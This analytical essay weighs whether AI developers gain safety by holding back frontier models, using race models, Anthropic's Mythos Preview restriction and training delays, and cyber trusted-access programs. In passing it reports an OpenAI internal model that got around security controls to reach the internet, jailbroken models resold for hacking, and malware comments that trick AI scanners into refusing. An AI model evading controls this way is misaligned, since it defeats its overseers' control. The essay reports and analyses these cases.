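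Statements that AI companies make before they are sure their rivals will wait can't show whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The Anthropic Institute's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) argues that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up. A company in either game could honestly say these things, because in both games it prefers everyone waiting to everyone releasing. The games differ in what the company does once it is sure its rivals will wait.

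Developers' conduct is better evidence than their statements, but it is mixed. According to a critical blog post, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, then dropped that commitment in February 2026. In October, Mowshowitz took the company's share filing to mean that it would not slow down unilaterally. Five weeks later, it unilaterally delayed training its next model. One explanation is that a company risks so little with a short delay that it hardly needs to trust its rivals. The same company might still refuse to wait nine months unless its rivals waited too.

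### Races with more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution makes a team less likely to finish first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

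A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and it would now win with a more dangerous AI, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or take full precautions if that number is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

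Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability only | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
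| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them generally make disaster more likely. But more teams make it less likely when capability matters much more than shortcuts (a large μ) and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

More surprisingly, the outcome in every column is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then have no particular reason to cut precautions. When everyone has full information, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1, which means full precautions. If *e* is 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead takes a tenth of full precautions.

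This seems to conflict with Askell and colleagues, who want companies to be more open so that they can trust each other, but the two papers are mostly about different information. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, and a reason to wait if it can check that the rival is keeping a promise. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because anyone who checks whether a rival is holding back a finished model also learns that the model exists.

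### Does the real market look like these models?

Frontier developers are close together, as assumed in the models, and they know a good deal about each other's released products from public tests. They know less about unreleased products, so they can easily overestimate how close a rival is.

The prize for finishing first is much smaller than Armstrong and colleagues assume. In their model, one team wins everything and the race ends. AI companies release a new model every few months, and a company that falls behind still has customers. Even in its rough third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first always helps, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulations. Their analysis assumes, as a pessimistic case, that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. That assumption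 looks reasonable for a delay of many months, but less so for a delay of six weeks.

The 2013 model leaves out part of the incentive to release early when the risk is cyberattacks. It assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, including the one that caused it. But when an attacker uses a newly released AI model against a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, and the developer may bear almost none. The 2013 model also assumes that safety slows the building of an AI, whereas a developer that delays deployment keeps its technical lead and loses only some of the time in which it could have profited from that lead.

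### Evidence that waiting can pay

Drug companies also want to reach the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and buyers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The same forces could restrain AI developers, but less strongly. Buyers can't easily judge how dangerous a model is. A company can't be made to pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest harms. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, which makes it hard to sue the developer.

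Reputation may matter more for a company that sells itself as careful. In September, Amodei argued that Anthropic could build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic's share filing warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed Amodei's own reputation among the risks to the business, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Business customers also have a direct interest in caution, since attackers could use the same models against them. But caution can deter investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some could value the stock less because Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests.

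Investors seemed to take the opposite view on November 30, when Amodei announced the training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open. They closed up 15.86%, adding $190 billion to the company's market value, according to the Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). That report attributed the rise partly to greater trust in the company and partly to bargain hunting after the shares fell below their $83 offering price.

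Investors had other reasons to buy that day. Reuters reported that Anthropic was about to announce something about the security of encryption, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed the rise mostly to that news and the rumors around it. 金融界 pointed instead to rumors of strong November sales. The wider market also rose, with the Nasdaq gaining 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before Amodei announced anything, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) shows.

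The $190 billion rise was more than 200 times the sales lost in the six-week example, so the delay can hardly account for most of it. Anthropic had also postponed training, not a release, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would treat a company that kept a finished model from paying customers. One market reaction, to a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks, cannot establish that investors reward delay, though it does suggest that they didn't regard six weeks as a disaster. Testing whether they reward caution would take several delays at different companies, on days without other big news, including at least one delay to a model that was ready to sell.

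## Can one company buy time by holding back alone?

A developer that holds back a model alone buys time only until it releases the model or someone else releases a comparable one without adequate safeguards, whichever comes first. If the developer waits nine weeks and a rival releases such a model after three, the delay has bought three weeks. A rival's release does less damage if the model's safeguards work, because attackers then get little help from it.

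The developer has to plan its hold without knowing when a rival will release. As a simple model, suppose a rival has the same chance of releasing each week and takes *m* weeks on average. A hold of *H* weeks then gains an average of *m*(1 − e^(−*H*/*m*)) weeks. The table uses *m* = 12 because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With three such rivals acting independently, the average wait for the first release is four weeks.

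| Planned hold | Average time bought, one rival | Average time bought, three rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 7.6 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| 37 weeks | 11.5 weeks | 4.0 weeks |

A short hold gains most of the intended time if there is one rival, and about half if there are three. A long hold adds little. A developer that watches its rivals can stop waiting when one of them releases, so it need not lose sales for the full 37 weeks required in the earlier patching example, but it can't count on getting that much time.

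### What the Mythos Preview hold bought

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks, according to Anthropic, so defenders' head start began before the public knew the model existed. In the same announcement, the company warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

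OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the AI Security Institute's tests within weeks. In early June, about nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse but kept the updated Mythos 5 restricted. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* described Fable 5 as the company's most powerful general release so far. The US government soon made Anthropic temporarily withdraw both models. About eleven weeks after the April announcement, an official called OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like".

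How much time this adds up to depends on how well the safeguards worked:

| Assumption | Time bought from April 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers could easily get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 | A few weeks |
| GPT-5.5's safeguards held, but those on Fable 5 did not | About 9 weeks |
| Both held, but those on GPT-5.6 did not | About 11 weeks, or longer if its first users were vetted |
| All of them held until open-weight models caught up | 4 to 7 months, if the usual gap applied |

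The last row is probably too generous. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests, so a persistent attacker had a fair chance of getting help from it unless the company's monitoring blocked them. This suggests that the benefit was mostly gone by the time OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 widely. The first row can't be ruled out, but the institute tests models without their cyber safeguards, so its result shows that GPT-5.5 had the skill and is only weak evidence of how easily a criminal could use it. A range of a few weeks to about three months seems reasonable.

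Even three months was short compared with the time needed for repairs. By late May, maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them, though Anthropic's partners could fix their own products much faster.

### Could smaller models already find the same flaws?

If attackers could already find these flaws with models that anyone could download, holding the model back gave defenders almost no extra time. The security company AISLE argued something close to this in April. It gave small, cheap open-weight models the pieces of code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicized, and reported that the models recovered much of the same analysis. AISLE also argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells its own AI system for finding flaws.

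The test left out the hardest part of the job, finding the right piece of code. An operating system has millions of lines, and a model that can recognize a flaw when shown one may raise thousands of false alarms when it has to search them all. Mythos Preview found nearly all of its flaws without human guidance, according to Anthropic. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that much other software uses to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake.

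Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview linked several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company.

AISLE's result does matter when an attacker already has a clue about where to look, such as a public patch. Smaller models can help with attacks of that kind, so holding back the newest model gives little protection against them. It gives more protection against the discovery of flaws nobody has noticed yet.

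### Did Anthropic have other reasons?

Sceptics have suggested that Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell Mythos Preview widely and presented this shortage as a voluntary sacrifice. The model was expensive. Once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic was also still renting costly short-term computing power in the third quarter.

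But a company that is short of computing power can raise its price further or limit how much each customer uses, without choosing customers by whether they maintain critical software. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic planned to test new cyber safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before offering Mythos-class models to everyone. The release of Fable 5 nine weeks later is consistent with either explanation, because the safeguards and the supply of computing power could both have improved by then.

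Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company that built it, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that November. But the institute's tests showed that the danger was real. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic improves the industry also depends on the company benefiting from its caution, so a gain in reputation doesn't prove bad faith.

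The motive for the hold doesn't change how much time it bought, but it does affect what to expect next time. If Anthropic could not have served many more customers in April, the hold cost it less than one would estimate from the sales figures, and it is weaker evidence that a developer will hold back a model it could sell at full scale.

### The delays of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei described several delays in one essay, and press reports ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. Nolan also called it a pause in the release of the next model, while correctly explaining that the company had pushed back its training. The essay treats these as separate measures:

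| Measure | What Anthropic is delaying | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | January at the earliest |
| Pause in general release | The launch of new frontier models to ordinary customers | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | After more testing and stronger controls |
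| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models | 14 days after training |

The six weeks apply only to the first row. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describe it correctly, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with the second row.

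The pause in general release is the only one of the four that keeps a finished model from paying customers. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says Anthropic had pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. So Anthropic was again waiting for its own safeguards, and release did not depend on how many of the world's machines were patched. The pause has no fixed end, and its value to defenders will depend on whether a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards first.

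Nobody can steal or misuse Anthropic's next model during the six-week training delay, because the model does not exist yet. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, according to Lotz, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Anthropic's delay therefore came after a rival had also lost training time.

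A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just the normal gap between training runs, which Anthropic could spend on later stages of training for models it had just finished. An outsider can't easily tell, but another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's staffing changes are better evidence that it is making a real sacrifice. Nolan reported that, according to Amodei, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

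### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

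The group uses a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research behind their successors. The group compares when AI reaches a given level of ability with and without a delay. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the model produces a wide range of results, and the published figure is the middle one.

Most of the six weeks is recovered because the delay stops a pretraining run while research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep using their existing models to help find better methods, so a run that starts in January can use ideas that weren't available in November. Anthropic's next model could then arrive several weeks late and still be better than the one it would have trained in November. That would reconcile the two numbers, because Amodei was measuring how much a delay hurts a company in a close race, while Lifland was measuring how much later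 dangerous AI arrives.

The 14-day waiting period is shorter but delays progress more because it applies to every new model. Lifland predicts that keeping it in place throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

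In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate how much waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might give an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not give that much time.

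The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause, so it has some reason to stress how little six weeks achieves. Its model is also speculative, since nobody has seen AI take over most AI research. But the main point doesn't depend on the model's details. A company that keeps doing research while it delays training is set back by less than the length of the delay. In the earlier patching example, owners would repair only about 3% of the remaining vulnerable machines in two or three days. The training delay is easier to justify by what Anthropic does with the six weeks, particularly if Anthropic makes the next model harder to steal.

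### Can one company lead others to wait?

A company that holds back alone could gain much more time if it persuaded rivals to hold back too. In Amodei's "race to the top", a developer adopts a careful practice, publishes the method, and makes it attractive for others to copy. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

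Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He argues that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but well enough, and has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also rejects the idea that the race to the top means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

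The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this is a bad trade. Anthropic, in his view, is running two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. If even the safest practices from the first race are far too weak, the harm from the second outweighs the benefit of the first. Mowshowitz adds that a company in second place can also set an example, as Amodei concedes, so Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all its influence. The recruitment story may also be less reliable than it sounds, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever practice it values.

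Events in 2026 give some support to the idea of a race to the top. In mid-April, about a week after Anthropic announced its program for defenders, OpenAI gave vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with strong cyber abilities, though it may have already planned to do so. After Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly critical post, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

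None of these cases shows a rival giving up sales because Anthropic had. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of an older model while it prepared to sell the newer one, and its training delay in September came before Anthropic's and followed an incident at OpenAI. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published one proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. Their essay suggests agreement about the problem, but it did not hold back a model. Companies seem less likely to copy expensive practices, such as holding back a deployment, than cheap ones.

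A company could also build up a lead first and hold back later. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as early as they can, work on its safety, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals overtake them. In theory, this gives the longest useful hold. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this is the same policy as an openly aggressive race, since both sides believe that they are the good ones and must get there first. The useful hold also can't last longer than the company's lead, which CA23 expects to be less than a month for Anthropic. And the company would have to know when its rivals were about to release, which they have good reason to hide.

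Irving (2026) defends a more limited commitment in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Under it, one company would publicly stop its frontier training, move the researchers to alignment and product work, and limit its losses by starting again if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

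Irving doubts that it is any easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others do. A company that makes such a promise must later decide whether its rivals have met the condition. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. A company that pauses first doesn't have to make that decision before it starts, though it must still judge when its rivals have failed to follow.

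Anthropic's training delay, which has a planned restart in January, resembles a small version of Irving's proposal. The important difference is that Anthropic tied the restart to its own security and alignment, not to what its rivals do. The delay can therefore end on time even if rivals don't follow, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to wait longer if they do.

### What the companies' own rules allow

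Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out the protections a model needs once its abilities become dangerous. All three frameworks give the company some flexibility if a rival does not wait.

| Framework | What the company may do if a rival does not wait |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions |
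| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Make its own use of the protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Carry on, since it commits to a delay only when it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Before lowering its requirements, the company must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risks and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far one careless competitor could lead OpenAI to lower its requirements, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Google DeepMind's wording sets no comparable conditions and reflects the company's view that its protections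 reduce the risk to society only if other developers provide similar ones.

What Anthropic's policy requires depends on the company's position in the race. A company that is level with its rivals, or slightly behind, has no duty to stop, and when the leaders are a few months apart, a company can easily conclude that it isn't clearly in front. The reasoning behind the policy is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people who work at frontier companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

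These clauses follow the same logic as the time-bought rule, since a company gains little by withholding an ability that attackers can already get elsewhere. But it can be hard to decide when that has happened. In the spring of 2026, a company could have cited GPT-5.5's test results as proof that a rival had caught up with Mythos Preview, or GPT-5.5's safeguards as proof that the model had not yet given attackers the same skill. A company that wants to release its own model has a reason to choose the first interpretation. And because all three frameworks deal with the developer's own protections, a company can satisfy its framework and release a model while most of the machines the model could attack are still unpatched.

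## Does a hold slow defenders more than attackers?

A hold gives defenders time, but it also keeps most of them from using the model. In June 2026 Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

The objection that a hold slows defenders more than attackers depends on three premises: defenders obey a developer's access rules, attackers get equivalent help from stolen, open-weight or rival models, and most defenders are outside the vetted group. If all three are true, a hold delays repairs but does little to delay attacks. The first is hard to dispute, since a hospital won't buy model access from criminals. The other two depend on which models attackers were using in 2026 and which defenders had access.

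### How trusted access works

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. On June 2, eight weeks after the launch, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use Mythos Preview. Many came from sectors with few members in the original group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

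These industries joined so late that a water company in the second group had at most a week with Mythos Preview before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to ordinary customers on June 9. The company's head start was longer if Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from using the model's hacking capabilities.

OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders, while about 50 organizations were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. But GPT-5.4-Cyber was worse than Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

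By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them on one published vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit to demonstrate the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, used the exploit to break into a test server.

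Approval therefore doesn't give a defender everything the model can do. In August OpenAI reorganized its program, Daybreak, into a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for specialists. It then tested the models on advanced requests, such as linking several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% for Red members. The test left out routine work such as reviewing code, where Blue membership helps more. But Axios reported at the time that many defenders had been complaining about refusals from all the leading models.

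Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Confirming flaws, analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
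| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None, since the US government helps review each one |

Individuals must show photo identification. Organizations need a second proof of identity at login and must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. The two higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organization controls. By default, Anthropic records how members use the models so it can look for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for its clients, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

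Such conditions make it harder for a thief to get in through a member's account. They also take staff time, which a bank can spare more easily than a small waterworks. And a member can lose access through no fault of its own. OpenAI has apologized for wrongly disrupting some Daybreak users' access, and told those affected to apply again without guaranteeing that they would regain it.

### Who was left out?

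Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most 0.1% of that number. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, or at most 1%. So most defenders were outside the vetted group.

At first the group excluded even CISA, the agency that helps protect American banks and power plants. Two sources told Axios in April that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although other government agencies were using it (*Scoop*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had the model, and Anthropic later offered access to the European Union. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own cyber model. Most other governments had neither model, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes growing concern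 about a global gap.

The White House also influenced which organizations got access. When Anthropic asked to admit more of them in the spring, the White House opposed the plan on security grounds, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy.

Local governments and utilities had to wait for help designed for them. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic offered state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in credits for its Claude models. OpenAI followed in September with $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for defenders such as water and power utilities, community banks and local governments. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company wants them to use the aid within six months. That program began almost five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

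Small companies faced high prices as well as access rules. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in an interview that the security company Palo Alto Networks spent about a million dollars running Mythos over its own code (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC said that many midsize companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered attacks (Axios, 2026, *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*).

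But lack of access to the newest model may not be these companies' main problem. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies that couldn't get Mythos ran GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini over their code and still found plenty of flaws. Of 18 vulnerabilities in one batch from curl, AISLE found six with its own mix of models, and Mythos Preview found one. Security leaders without access to the restricted models told Bloomberg Law (2026) that they were trying open-source models and AI agents.

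Volunteer maintainers also needed the model less than the objection suggests, because some were already struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports. Giving all of them Mythos Preview in April would have produced more findings for the same few people to check, though they could also have used it to write patches.

### The security leaders' letter

The best-known protest on behalf of defenders is an open letter that Stamos organized in June, after the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter asked the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures by the Sunday evening after the withdrawal, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 within days. The signatories included security executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Google,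 though they signed as individuals. Stamos now works at Corridor, an AI security startup, so he has some commercial interest in access to good models.

Stamos and colleagues' *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) argues that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Researchers at Amazon had prompted the government's order by finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to the letter, the workaround only let them ask whether a chosen piece of code was insecure, a question that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also answer. The signatories concluded that the order had taken the best models from defenders without preventing any real danger.

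One problem with this argument is that if other models can do the same work, defenders lose as little as attackers do when Fable 5 disappears. Zack Korman, who cofounded the AI security startup Embroidery, told SC Media that the letter's statements contradict each other. He also pointed out that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos even if the government gave way.

Stamos partly resolves the contradiction by distinguishing between the two models. In the interview with Hendrix, he describes Mythos as probably the best model for finding flaws. A user can give it the whole Linux kernel, let it search for hours and then ask for a working attack. Amazon hadn't claimed to get Fable 5 to do that. So there was little reason to withdraw Fable 5 over a skill that other models shared, but more reason to keep Mythos from the public. Stamos also doesn't object to giving defenders early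 access, and he speaks approvingly of Glasswing. The letter is a better argument against the June order than against Anthropic's hold in April.

The signatories also worried that if the government punishes companies for models that can find flaws, the companies may remove abilities that defenders already use. Defenders could still lack those abilities after the order ends. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings and said that no fix would leave the model as useful for defense, according to Axios.

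OpenAI made a similar complaint two weeks after the order. The government had asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers at first. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to making it permanent, because it "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders and other users who need them. OpenAI sent officials a list of proposed customers and received feedback, but its executives couldn't explain how the government chose among them, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

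OpenAI would also have earned more from a full release, and six weeks later it held back Astra on its own initiative. By then, it evidently accepted that a model could be too dangerous to release immediately, even if defenders wanted it. Its June complaint is therefore better evidence about government control than about holds in general.

### What attackers used in 2026

Attackers already had AI that helped them. In February, Google reported that criminals were selling Xanthorox as an independent hacking model when it ran on jailbroken commercial models. Criminals also stole API keys to access such models, ITPro reported in *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had built with AI. Only about 50 organizations had Mythos Preview at the time, so the attackers probably used another model. The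 cheap open models and resold commercial access that the NCSC described in November are also alternatives to Mythos Preview.

This only partly supports the premise that attackers have substitutes, because the substitutes they had were for models already on sale. None of these reports shows criminals using a copy of Mythos Preview or an equally good model during the first weeks of the hold, although AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026* says an unauthorized group reportedly got into Mythos Preview itself. Criminals who depend on stealing access to commercial services or deceiving their providers will get a new model the same way once it goes on general sale. This is a reason to expect a hold to keep the newest skills from them for a while, though it won't prevent the attacks they can already carry out.

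The evidence is incomplete because AI companies mainly see misuse of their own services. Their logs don't include attackers who run open-weight models on private computers. Open models also improved during every hold.

General release would matter most to less skilled attackers. A spy agency with its own experts gains less from a new public model than people who know only a little about security, and there are many more of those people. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of Anthropic, matched 832 accounts to a standard catalog of hacking techniques and found patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical skill shows how dangerous they are. Stamos told Hendrix that in 2025, mediocre 22-year-olds who hunt bugs legally suddenly began finding very complicated flaws with AI models that anyone could buy. He added that a complete beginner still couldn't do this.

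Attackers have also found a way to use safeguards against defenders. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* reports that a criminal group Google tracks as UNC6780 pasted designs for biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malware so that AI security scanners would refuse to read the file. Trusted access to a newly released model might not prevent this, because Anthropic's verification program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, not those for biology.

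### How a few companies can protect everyone else

A hold can protect many people even if few organizations have access to the model. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never used an AI model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. If Glasswing's members maintain most of the software that people depend on, 200 organizations could be enough to repair much of it.

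But software makers can't do all of a defender's work. A hospital may have written some of its own code, set up its network badly or failed to notice an intruder, and a patch from Google won't help with any of that. Stamos told Hendrix that defenders probably can't solve the problem by patching alone and also need AI to detect and respond to attacks. For small companies, access to a good flaw finder would deal with only part of the danger. In Verizon's data, attackers exploited a vulnerability in about a quarter of the incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Axios reported that Adamski advised such companies to improve the basics, such as checking users' identities and limiting what each user can reach.

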